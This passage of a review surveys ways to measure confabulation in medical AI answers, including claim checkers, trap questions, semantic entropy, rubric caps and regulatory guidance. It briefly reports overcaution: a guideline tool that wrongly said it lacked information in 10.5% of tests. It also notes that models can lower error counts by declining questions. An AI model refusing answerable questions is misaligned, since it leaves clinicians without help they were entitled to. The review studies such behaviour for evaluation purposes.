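All these rates are calculated as if the checker's verdicts were correct. Masimov and colleagues tested that assumption by reviewing every claim a checker rejected. They wrote 160 cardiology questions, most of them about patients from published case reports, and a practising internist approved each one. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, then compared each claim with five passages from European cardiology guidelines. It rejected claims 606 times across four ways of searching the guidelines, each run three times.

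| Result of the review | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Fewer than half of the rejections were real errors. The true share may be slightly higher, because the internist re-examined only the claims that the first review had classed as real errors, so the re-examination could only lower the count.

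The checker also approved false claims. The internist judged 100 approved claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After correction for how the sample was drawn, an estimated 3.2% of approved claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That is about 450 of the 14,274 approved claims, more than the 284 wrong claims that the checker caught.

The two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The checker rejected 606 claims, and the estimates imply that roughly 740 were wrong, though the true number could be from about 380 to 1,250. An overall error rate can therefore be about right even when half of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong. But the cancellation is luck and might not happen for a model that makes different errors, so small differences between two models' error rates are hard to trust.

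The errors that got through were subtle. One claim, which appeared in two answers, put the threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute when the guideline gives 170. Another presented a moderate recommendation as the strongest kind. Of the 59 distinct errors that the checker caught at least once, 42% were wrong numbers, such as thresholds or doses, and 10% cited a part of the guideline for content it doesn't contain. A claim-level check does examine such numbers, which rubrics mostly leave out, but it has to be most precise on them.

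Repeated runs seemed to help. A single run found 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues conclude that one run misses most hallucinations. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some of the missed errors may not have been in the answer being checked.

A stronger judge helped somewhat. GPT-5.4 reviewed the same 606 claims and rejected 383, of which 234 were real errors. Requiring both models to reject a claim would raise the share of real errors from 47% to 61%. Over a sample that also included approved claims, the two models agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 saw only the five passages that the first checker had seen, so it could not make up for a poor search. It was also judging answers it had written. The experiment does not test a leading model with free access to the web,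 which might do much better than either.

False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrote each rejected claim, and only 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error that the checker still rejected. But the rewriting had introduced 17 of these 49 errors. In some cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and GPT-5.4 replaced it with a false one.

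Guidelines change every few years, so a claim can be right by one edition and wrong by the next. Masimov and colleagues do not count the 37 such cases in the last row of the table as hallucinations, yet a doctor who follows a superseded threshold may still treat a patient wrongly. A checker can also reject a correct claim when the evidence is newer than the checker. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, GPT-4.1 labelled real studies as invented because of their dates. Web access should reduce this problem if the search finds the current edition and the model relies on it.

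Sometimes no edition of a guideline settles whether a claim is correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, compared the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional with authoritative guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28, did not address 67, and acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus on 9. An answer that met one of the 28 contradicted criteria would earn points from the rubric but fail a check against the guideline. The count of 28 is rough because a language model did most of the sorting, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, about the same as the share of contradictions. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a medical fact-checker has to decide whether a claim is correct, whether it applies clinically, and whether it holds in the particular context. A guideline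 passage may settle only whether the claim is correct.

### Errors that a claim count leaves out

A simple count of false claims gives the wrong year for a clinical trial the same weight as a hundredfold overdose. A model could improve its rate by correcting dates but not doses. OpenAI partly addressed this in 2025 by distinguishing major from minor errors, and other evaluations weight errors by severity.

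These measures can miss invented facts about the patient. Masimov and colleagues sorted the claims in answers about patients into guideline facts and patient-specific statements, and the checker automatically marked the patient-specific statements unverifiable. This is sensible, but it means the invented tetracycline allergy described earlier would never count as an error.

An omission produces no claim to check, so an answer that recommends the right antibiotic but leaves out a vital warning can have an error rate of zero. So can an answer that only advises seeing a doctor. Saying less is sometimes the right choice. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly without web access, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer model didn't answer more questions correctly, but it declined to answer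 about half of them. For a patient with chest pain, however, leaving out the need for urgent care could be worse than getting a detail wrong, and the answer with the omission would have the lower error rate.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can also remove the reasoning that connects them. In the cirrhosis case described earlier, an answer could report every negative test correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the abdominal fluid was not infected. The mistake is in the inference from the test results to the conclusion, which a list of separate claims leaves out. The list would include the conclusion itself, but that claim is about one patient, and no web search could show that nobody had sampled the fluid.

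## How can confabulation be measured with patient records, planted traps and repeated questions?

The patient's record can show things that a web search can't, such as whether anyone sampled the abdominal fluid in the cirrhosis case. Comparing an answer with the record is one way to detect confabulation without looking up medical facts. Researchers also plant falsehoods in questions to see whether a model accepts them, and repeat questions to see whether the answers change.

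### Checking a note against the consultation

The comparison is easiest when the model only has to report what somebody said. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write clinical notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. They tested 18 combinations of prompt and workflow on 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes, and recruited 50 doctors to check them.

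Two doctors reviewed each note sentence by sentence. They marked a sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and marked an omission if the note left out a clinically relevant sentence from the transcript. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
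|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions. The 3.45% omission rate makes omissions look rarer than they were because it is a share of everything said in the consultation, and a transcript had about 110 sentences while a note had about 29. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions, so the model may have done no worse than people, although the earlier study may have counted differently.

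The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad set-ups. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list. This set-up produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while another without the extra step produced nine. Perhaps the facts lost their context when the model separated them, as medical advice can lose its conditions when a checker splits it into claims. Rewriting the prompt, partly to make the model write "unknown" where the transcript was silent, cut major omissions from 24 to 10. Major hallucinations fell from four to one, but these are too few cases to show much.

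This method is the most direct test for an invented patient fact, such as the irregular pulse described earlier. It would also catch a false justification that relies on an invented allergy. It catches a wrong dose only if the doctor said a different one, so a note that faithfully repeats a doctor's mistake passes. It can also catch an unsupported inference, such as a note that blames a rash on a new drug when the doctor never made the connection. Only 10% of the hallucinations were about causes, probably because writing a note rarely requires drawing conclusions.

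### Following an invented finding through a case

In a longer conversation, an invented fact can affect advice that the model gives several messages later. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MedBench v5*, tracked this in 90 cases that release information in stages. Each case has eight versions: the original, and every combination of three changes, which are leaving out evidence, adding a contradictory statement, and delaying test results. After each turn, a judge model lists the factual claims in the reply and marks those that the facts released so far do not support. Three of the resulting measures are:

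numerical fabrication ratio = fabricated numerical claims ÷ all numerical claims

persistence ratio = hallucinations that reappear in later turns ÷ hallucinations introduced

cross-contamination ratio = times that later reasoning relies on a hallucination ÷ opportunities to do so

In this invented three-turn case, a 58-year-old woman has a fever and a cough. Italics mark the numbers that the model made up.

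| Turn | New facts | Numbers in the reply | Decisions in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature 38.9 °C, pulse 104 | 38.9, 104, *oxygen saturation 91%*, *white cell count 16* | None |
| 2 | X-ray shows a shadow on the right lung | 38.9, *91%* | Diagnoses pneumonia from the X-ray; sends her to hospital because of the 91% |
| 3 | White cell count 8 | 8, 104 | Recommends oxygen because her level "was low" |

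Three of the eight numbers are fabricated, so the numerical fabrication ratio is 0.38. One of the model's two hallucinations, the oxygen saturation, reappeared, so the persistence ratio is 0.50. If each of the three decisions counts as an opportunity, the cross-contamination ratio is 0.67, because two relied on the invented saturation. The real white cell count replaced the invented one, but nobody measured her oxygen, so the 91% went uncorrected. The treatment advice in the last reply depends on a fabricated number, although the reply itself contains none.

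The next table gives results for the 50 text-only cases. The first figure in each cell is for the original version, and the second is for the version with some evidence missing and some delayed.

| Model | Numerical fabrication | Persistence | Cross-contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.12 → 0.13 |
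| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.08 → 0.17 |

Missing and delayed evidence hardly changed how often these models made up numbers, but it made their hallucinations last longer. Persistence also rose in all six comparisons on cases with images or agent tasks. Ding and colleagues conclude that the main risk comes from hallucinations that persist and spread rather than from the initial fabrication. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because a hallucination has more chances to reappear if delaying evidence adds turns to a conversation. The evidence on cross-contamination is weaker, since that ratio barely rose for two of the models in the table and fell in two of the other six comparisons.

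Adding a contradictory statement to these difficult cases lowered persistence for all three models, to between 0.08 and 0.13. An obvious conflict may prompt a model to recheck its earlier output.

All these ratios depend on the judge model's labels. Ding and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings on 440 ordinary benchmark answers and found only fair agreement (weighted kappa of 0.32), but they did not test the hallucination labels in that comparison. Doses are a likely source of labeling mistakes, because a correctly recommended dose may be missing from the patient's facts, just as an invented one would be.

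The ratios work best for invented patient facts and the inferences that depend on them. An unsupported inference from *true* facts, like the textbook explanation of the high globulins, counts only if the judge flags a conflict with the reference answer. For false justifications, another ratio gives the hallucinated share of the evidence behind the final conclusion. It was 0.04 or 0.05 in the original text cases. The judge can detect a wrong detail about the patient, but it has no medical reference for checking general advice.

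### Traps in the question

Researchers who set a trap choose the error in advance, so they can write criteria for it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 4,695 tests this way for *MHB*, using HealthBench conversations and published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the conversations to include falsehoods, wrote misleading questions about the case reports, and drafted about four criteria per test. A panel of 60 physicians checked that the traps were plausible but false and that the criteria fitted them.

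In one of the original conversations, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant tells them to call emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue, and the user asks how best to rest. A safe reply has to contradict the assistant's earlier message. The draft criterion only required the reply to advise seeking medical attention if the symptoms persisted, so the physicians changed it to require urging emergency care for a possible heart attack. In another test, the assistant is asked for the "CRHI" of a man's tumour, an index that does not exist.

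The best of the six models, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a "hallucination rate" of 29.1%, and the worst, Qwen3-235B, had 59.0%. These rates are the share of criteria failed, not the share of answers that contain a hallucination. One of the three criteria in the CRHI test requires the answer to discuss the patient's kidney function. An answer that rejects the index but leaves out the kidneys would have a hallucination rate of 33% even if it contained no false statements.

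All six models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on traps it had written. Failure rates also varied by type of task. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 16.5% of the criteria for conversations but 34.6% of those for case reports.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler trap, inserting one fabricated medical detail into otherwise standard clinical cases. GPT-5 accepted the detail or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single prompt meant to prevent this reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. Because the prompt helped so much, ignorance was probably not the main cause of the failures. But a model could also get a low rate by doubting everything unfamiliar, as GPT-4.1 did when it called real studies fabricated. A test also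 needs obscure but real details to rule this out.

Accepting a planted detail and elaborating on it are different mistakes. Suppose a case mentions an invented blood test. A model that lists the test among the patient's findings has accepted the false detail, but it has not hallucinated by Asgari and colleagues' definition, because the source mentions the test. If the model explains what the result means, it has made up something new.

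*What's in a Name?* (2026) examines such elaborations with fictitious drugs. Its annotators studied 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. They could trace every claim to real drugs in 22 answers, some claims in 33, and none in 15. Models often inferred from the name which real drug the invented one resembled, then gave it that drug's properties. For example, a model might describe "Neurostatin", an invented drug that Lu and colleagues mention, as a cholesterol drug because real ones have names ending in "-statin". Most answers that accepted an invented drug expressed no uncertainty. A search would reveal that the drug's name is invented, but the description can still be a subtle confabulation made of facts about real drugs.

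Doctors rarely invent tests or drugs, so these traps may not represent ordinary use. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies an earlier trap study by Omar as not mimicking real practice because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Patients with mistaken beliefs are more common. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient insists on a diagnosis over several messages without adding any symptoms. The diagnosis may be an unrelated disease or an invented one, such as "Avernex syndrome". For comparison, one patient only asks a clarifying question, and another expresses mild doubt without naming a disease. If the model changes its diagnoses as much for these two, the false belief is not causing the changes.

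Trap studies also need to consider how much harm each error could do, which Lu and colleagues did not measure. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which name something that does not exist. Any substantive elaboration on those 45 is unsupported by design, so the researchers could identify it without a reference book. They graded errors by severity because a fabricated protocol and a fabricated citation would lead a clinician to do different things.

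In principle, a trap can target any of the four kinds of subtle error. The 14 types in MHB include incorrect dosage guidelines, contradictions of the patient's facts and illogical inferences. The closest type to a false justification is an invented guideline cited to support a claim. But a model that rejects the "CRHI" and then misstates a chemotherapy dose could still pass, because the criteria were written for the trap.

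### Asking the same question again

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, needs neither a record nor a trap. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, on the assumption that a model that doesn't know will give different answers on different attempts. The calculation has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
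2. Software groups the answers by meaning, usually with a second model that judges whether each answer implies the other. "40 mg" and "forty milligrams" belong to the same group.
3. A formula turns the size of the groups into a score:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. The table applies the formula to ten answers about the daily dose of prednisolone in the earlier asthma example, where the correct dose was 40 mg.

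| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 40 mg ten times | 0 |
| 40 mg six times, 20 mg three times, 5 mg once | 0.90 |
| A different dose every time | 2.30 |
| 5 mg ten times | 0 |

The first and last rows have the same score, although one dose is right and the other is an eighth of what the patient needs. The formula uses only the shares, so it can't separate consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. If a model gives the same wrong dose 99% of the time, ten answers have a 90% chance of all agreeing on it. A hundred answers would probably include a different one, but the entropy would be only about 0.06. A model could learn such an error from an outdated guideline repeated in many of its training texts. The systems that repeated the same wrong answer in the hospital-record tests by Chatrath and colleagues would also have scored zero.

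Grouping the answers can also go wrong. Li and Du note that the result may depend on the order in which the software compares answers, and that embeddings can place contradictory statements close together. Their version combines embedding similarity with a check of whether two answers imply each other, and lets an answer belong partly to several groups. This may make the score more reliable, but it still measures disagreement, so it would also miss a false answer that the model gives consistently. They limit their method to short answers, so applying it to a treatment plan would mean turning the plan into many separate questions.

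Semantic entropy is most useful for detecting wrong details that vary between repeated answers. It can also reveal an invented patient fact if one answer gives a potassium of 4.1 and the next gives 3.6, but not if every answer gives "normal". It detects an unsupported inference only if some answers reach a different conclusion. It may miss a false justification, depending on how the answers are grouped. If the software compares only the recommendations, ten answers that recommend amoxicillin form one group, even if half of them cite an allergy that the patient does not have.

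### Rewording the question

The test that Kim, Gal and colleagues use to separate confabulations from semantic illusions needs an answer key, so it classifies known errors instead of finding new ones. If a model's first answer about the prednisolone dose is "5 mg", the label depends on its answers when the wording, instructions or sampling settings change:

| Answers under the other conditions | Label |
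|---|---|
| Correct at least once | Semantic illusion |
| Never correct, but uncertain at least once | Expressed uncertainty |
| Always wrong and never uncertain | Confabulation |

This sense of "confabulation" is narrower than the one defined at the start, so "entrenched error" is a clearer name for the last category. A single correct answer makes an error a semantic illusion, so adding conditions can lower the number of entrenched errors but not raise it. A lucky guess can also change the label, which is a problem especially for questions with only two possible answers.

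To find out how many rewordings the test needs, Kim, Gal and colleagues wrote 30 for each question and repeated the labelling with smaller samples. About ten were enough for the labels to agree well with those from the full set (kappa of about 0.8). Even with ten rewordings per claim, testing a long medical answer with 30 claims would take 300 extra questions.

They then evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using trivia and other factual questions and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty. The table shows how highly these seven scored each type of error, from 0 to 1, and how many errors they missed. For the last two columns, the researchers added a condition in which they invited the model to say "I don't know".

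| Type of error | Mean score | Missed | Mean score, with invitation | Missed, with invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched error | 0.54 | 34.2% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 0.43 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim, Gal and colleagues do not count as hallucination. With the invitation, the detectors missed half of the entrenched errors. That figure is uncertain because the invitation reduced entrenched errors from 36% to 4% of all wrong answers, and the seven methods differed widely. The pattern still matters when choosing a detector, because a good overall score may come largely from answers in which the model admits its doubt anyway, while the detector misses confident errors.

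The label rules complicate this conclusion because a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough for the label "expressed uncertainty", even if the model answered the original question firmly. A patient who asked only the original question would have seen a confident falsehood, and a detector that flagged it would have been useful.

Entrenched errors were also hard to correct. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the entrenched errors. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the entrenched errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read the model's internal activity detected entrenched errors best, but users of closed models such as GPT-5 do not have access to that activity.

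## How can a clinical evaluation report a rubric score and a hallucination measure together?

A rubric mostly measures what an answer includes. Claim checks, patient records and repeated questions can expose false statements that no criterion covers, but most of these methods miss what an answer leaves out. An evaluator who uses both kinds of measure has to decide whether to publish two results or merge them. The review of clinical rubrics by Jiang and colleagues favours keeping them apart, as one of five commitments for evaluating clinical reasoning:

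1. *Yes-or-no items.* Evaluators describe each quality in words that people can discuss, then turn the description into yes-or-no questions for the grader.
2. *Completeness apart from correctness.* An answer gets one result for covering what it should and another for being right.
3. *Case-specific weights and safety caps.* Evaluators list what an answer to this case must, may and must not contain, and weight each item by clinical importance. A serious safety failure limits the total, whatever the answer earns elsewhere.
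4. *Order checks.* For a patient with a long record, the evaluation tests whether the answer keeps events in sequence and recognises when a later entry replaces an earlier one.
5. *Agreement corrected for chance.* Evaluators report kappa instead of raw agreement, and test whether the grader favours answers in a particular position.

Most of the supporting evidence comes from outside medicine. In one experiment that the review cites, switching to yes-or-no questions raised average agreement between evaluators by 0.45 across twelve grading models. That figure is raw agreement, which an audit of 21 grading models found to be 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

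The best evidence for separating completeness from correctness is a test of expert-level writing in nine fields, one of them medicine. On average, models covered more than two thirds of the items on the experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. In their simplest form, the two results are:

completeness = weight of required items present ÷ weight of all required items

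correctness = claims found true ÷ claims checked

Experts write the list of required items in advance, whereas the claims come from the answer itself. If an evaluator instead measured correctness with a list of prohibited statements, as the third commitment suggests, an overdose that nobody had listed would pass, just as it passes an ordinary rubric.

Jiang and colleagues present the commitments as design recommendations, and nobody has yet tested an evaluation that combines all five.

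### A proposed rubric with its own hallucination count

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, by the same team (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026; first released in September, revised in October), divides an answer's quality into seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, temporal reasoning, uncertainty, safety and communication. Assessors score the applicable parts of each domain from 1 to 5. "Expressed" means that they judge the reasoning written in the answer, not the computation that produced it.

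The assessor records the number of unsupported claims beside the score for factual accuracy. A plausible finding that isn't in the patient's record, such as the irregular pulse described earlier, counts as unsupported. A defensible inference doesn't count if the answer qualifies it properly. When one error affects several scores, the assessor gives it a single identifier and links the scores to it, so that readers don't count it more than once.

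The paper also cites a formula from the website of a company, Omi Health, for turning unsupported claims into a score. The formula starts at 5 points and deducts 3 for each major unsupported claim, stopping at zero. Jiang and colleagues warn that it is illustrative and that nobody has validated it. Two major unsupported claims already bring the score to zero, so an answer with two scores the same as one with ten. The deduction for each is also the same whether the answer makes five claims in total or fifty.

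Averaging the domain scores is optional, and it can hide a dangerous error. Under the paper's suggested weights for communication and safety tasks, an answer that scores 1 for factual accuracy, 3 for safety and 5 for everything else averages 3.9 out of 5. The paper therefore adds a safety flag that a high average can't cancel. Before seeing any answers, the case writers list the actions and omissions that would trigger the flag.

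The flag has the same weakness as a hallucination penalty, because it covers only the dangers someone listed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an answer without a flag is not necessarily safe. They have not yet tested whether assessors agree when using the rubric, or whether its scores reflect clinical quality.

### Grading errors by severity

Some evaluators grade how serious errors are instead of only counting them. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, Babun and Oluş (2026) asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 common patient questions about procedural sedation, in which drugs relax a patient who can still respond. Two reviewers graded the 90 answers.

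| Grade | Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No confabulation | 4 (4.4%) |
| 1 | Minor overgeneralisation or incomplete statement | 84 (93.3%) |
| 2 | Moderate unsupported claim or partly misleading information | 2 (2.2%) |
| 3 | Major misleading or incorrect clinical information | 0 |

This table supports two accurate reports: 96% of the answers contained a confabulation, and 2% contained one worse than minor. The figures differ because grade 1 includes incomplete statements, many of which are omissions rather than false claims. Babun and Oluş acknowledge that their broad definition may explain the 96% figure.

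They also measured omissions directly, with a checklist of ten safety items such as fasting beforehand and not driving afterwards. The average answer left out 75% of them, but a missing item counted as an omission even if the patient had asked about something else.

The severity grades hardly separated the three chatbots. Only six answers got a grade other than 1, so each chatbot got a 1 on at least 24 of its 30 answers. But when ten anaesthesiologists rated the same answers for appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini averaged 4.73, Copilot 4.01 and ChatGPT 2.89. A hospital that saw only the severity grades would have missed this large difference in quality.

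The raw percentage also overstates how well the reviewers agreed on severity. They agreed on 96.7% of grades, but because so many answers were grade 1, chance alone would produce agreement of about 87%. Their weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67.

Although the test found no major errors in 90 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that when a test of *n* answers finds no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. The chatbots also date from January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

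### Three ways to report the paracetamol answers

In the earlier example, an adult with a tension headache received a sound answer recommending 500 mg of paracetamol and an otherwise identical one recommending 50,000 mg. Both scored 0.80, while a safe one-sentence reply scored 0.25. Suppose the two long answers contain 20 claims each, and a fourth answer matches the sound one except that it gives the wrong year for the drug's introduction.

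Suppose also that a claim check flags both errors, and a clinician confirms them and grades the overdose 3 and the wrong year 1. The severity-weighted rate in the table is the sum of these grades per 100 claims. The last column applies a safety cap, under which an answer with a confirmed grade 3 error can score at most 0.20:

capped score = the lower of the rubric score and 0.20

| Answer | Rubric score alone | Claim-level error rate | Severity-weighted rate | Rubric score with cap |
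|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Wrong year | 0.80 | 5% | 5 | 0.80 |
| 50,000 mg | 0.80 | 5% | 15 | 0.20 |
| One sentence | 0.25 | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

A hospital that saw only the rubric scores would think the first three answers were equally good. The claim-level rate shows that two of them contain an error, but not that one of those errors could kill a patient. The severity-weighted rate distinguishes the answers, although three wrong years would together still count as much as the overdose. The rubric score is still useful alongside these rates because it shows how little the one-sentence reply covers.

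The cap ranks the answer containing the overdose below the safe one-sentence reply, which the ten-point penalty discussed earlier failed to do. But the value of 0.20 is arbitrary. Neither paper by Jiang and colleagues proposes a figure, and with a cap of 0.30 the overdose answer would again score higher than the safe reply. A capped score is also ambiguous on its own, since an answer could score 0.20 for being dangerous or for being short. The cap works here only because a claim check found the overdose. If only the rubric's criteria could trigger the cap, the answer would still score 0.80.

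Averaging across answers creates another problem when a hospital is choosing between systems. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 200 questions each, and each system's answers contain 4,000 claims in total. System A makes 36 minor errors and four major ones. The major errors are in four different answers, each of which would otherwise score 0.80. System B makes 60 minor errors and no major ones.

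| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rubric score | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Claim-level error rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Severity-weighted rate | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean rubric score with cap | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Answers with a major error | 4 (2%) | 0 |

System A does better on every measure except the last. Even the cap barely changes its average, because it affects only four of 200 scores. Any report should therefore list the number of answers with a major error separately, however the evaluator weights the other measures.

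The hospital shouldn't conclude from this test that system B is safer. If both systems were equally prone to major errors, a split as uneven as four to none would occur about one time in eight. The hospital would do better to read the four dangerous answers and test more questions.

### Objections and replies

Combining the rubric score and the hallucination measure into one number hides the choice of how to weigh them, though it does make systems easier to compare. With separate numbers, system A can lead on one measure and system B on another, and each developer can advertise the more flattering result. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical test called Med-HALT that gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts 0.25 for a wrong one. If a blank answer earned nothing, that deduction would make guessing worthwhile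 for any model more than 20% sure of its answer. A hospital might want a much stricter rule for drug doses, but it couldn't apply one if the evaluation reported only a single total.

A hospital can set a limit on major errors, then rank the systems that meet it by rubric score. Jiang and colleagues would also allow a weighted total if evaluators fix the weights before seeing the results and publish the separate scores alongside the total.

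False alarms are a more serious difficulty. The web-search checker that Farrow and colleagues tried flagged 55.3% of unaltered answers, so automatically applying the cap to every flagged answer could lower the scores of more than half of the unaltered ones. Automated flags should therefore only select claims for a clinician to examine, and only confirmed major errors should trigger the cap. For cases the clinician can't decide, the proposed rubric has an "indeterminate" category, which assessors count separately from passes and failures.

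This makes the evaluation depend on clinicians, whose time is expensive. Croxford and colleagues add that many human evaluations rely on a single evaluator and a rubric made for one project, with no measure of agreement. But the workload may be manageable. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, the checker rejected about 4% of claims. At that rate, a clinician would examine about 160 of system A's 4,000 claims, which would take about 13 hours at five minutes each. Because that checker also approved many false claims, the clinician should also examine a sample of approved claims, starting with doses, contraindications and advice about urgency.

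A hospital may be able to afford human annotation before it buys a product, but repeating it every month is harder to afford. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an article by a consultancy that sells such evaluations, suggests that people could annotate 1,000 reports out of 10,000 to train a language model to judge the rest. This could work for common errors. But if one report in 500 has a major error, the 1,000 annotated reports will contain only about two, too few to show that the model can recognise them.

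The hardest objection is that severity depends on the patient. A 1,000 mg dose of paracetamol is ordinary for most adults but can be too much for someone who is very light or has liver disease. Evaluators can reduce the problem by describing the patient fully and deciding in advance what would count as a major error in that case. But real patients often leave out their weight and medical history, so a grade from a test case may not apply to them.

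The risk from an error depends on how likely readers are to notice it, as well as on the harm it could do. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on a 2025 workshop run by Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, points out that current risk frameworks ignore how well users can detect hallucinations. A pharmacist would stop a prescription for 50,000 mg of paracetamol but might not question 5 mg of prednisolone for an asthma attack, because that is a normal dose for other conditions. None of the severity scales described here takes into account how noticeable an error is.

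### Details to publish with the figures

The same answers can get quite different results with a different grader or source of evidence, so a hospital needs to know how the evaluator produced each figure. The report should list the grader model, its version, its instructions and its agreement with clinicians (kappa). That kappa covers only the rubric's criteria, so the report should also include how many planted errors the grader finds and how many sound claims it wrongly flags.

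The report should list the edition of each guideline used as evidence, give the date of any web search, and say how it counted claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute. It should also define a major error, say how often reviewers agreed on severity, and give separate figures for omissions and for unnecessary refusals to answer.

The report should give a confidence interval with each rate. For system A, it would list major errors in 4 of 200 answers (2%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. This interval accounts only for chance in which questions the test included. Repeating the test would show how much the results vary between runs, but it would not reveal errors that the checker misses every time.

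### What regulators and health systems require

The MHRA, NHS England and the US FDA have all published documents on errors in medical AI, but none of them requires developers to report a hallucination rate.

The MHRA comes closest to proposing a way to do this. People at its workshop suggested setting an acceptable percentage of hallucinations before approval, monitoring it afterwards, and grading the errors' clinical relevance. Manufacturers could publish their hallucination and omission rates in model cards, which are short documents describing a model's performance and limits. The workshop report, which states that it is not formal policy, describes hallucinations as plausible-sounding inaccuracies and counts one as major if it could have affected a clinical decision. But it also uses "faithfulness hallucinations" for true statements outside the system's intended scope or training data,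 so two manufacturers could both follow the report and count different things.

The workshop's case study shows why an evaluation should report an omission rate alongside a hallucination rate. SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines, produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while GPT-4o produced six in 80. But in 35 of its tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline wrongly responded that it lacked the information to answer, which GPT-4o never did. The developer later revised the tool to reduce these refusals.

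NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers software that drafts notes from consultations. It advises health organisations to ask suppliers for evidence on the "rate of errors, omissions and other dysfunctions", and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It doesn't set an acceptable rate. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the current version dates from July 2026 and accompanies a national registry of self-certified suppliers.

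Members of a US FDA advisory committee brought up hallucination rates when discussing how to evaluate generative AI devices, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. The agency then published a discussion paper in August 2026. The web page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence manufacturers will have to supply.

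Innolitics proposes something close to a combined report, with ten areas of testing that include false confidence, premature diagnosis, and dose calculations with implausible values. Manufacturers would set their pass marks in advance and provide more evidence when a wrong output could cause more harm. Graders, including any language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

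The only binding obligation among these examples applies to one company, Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the attorney general of Texas found this figure "likely inaccurate". The settlement describes hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading", which would include obvious typing errors as well as subtle confabulations.

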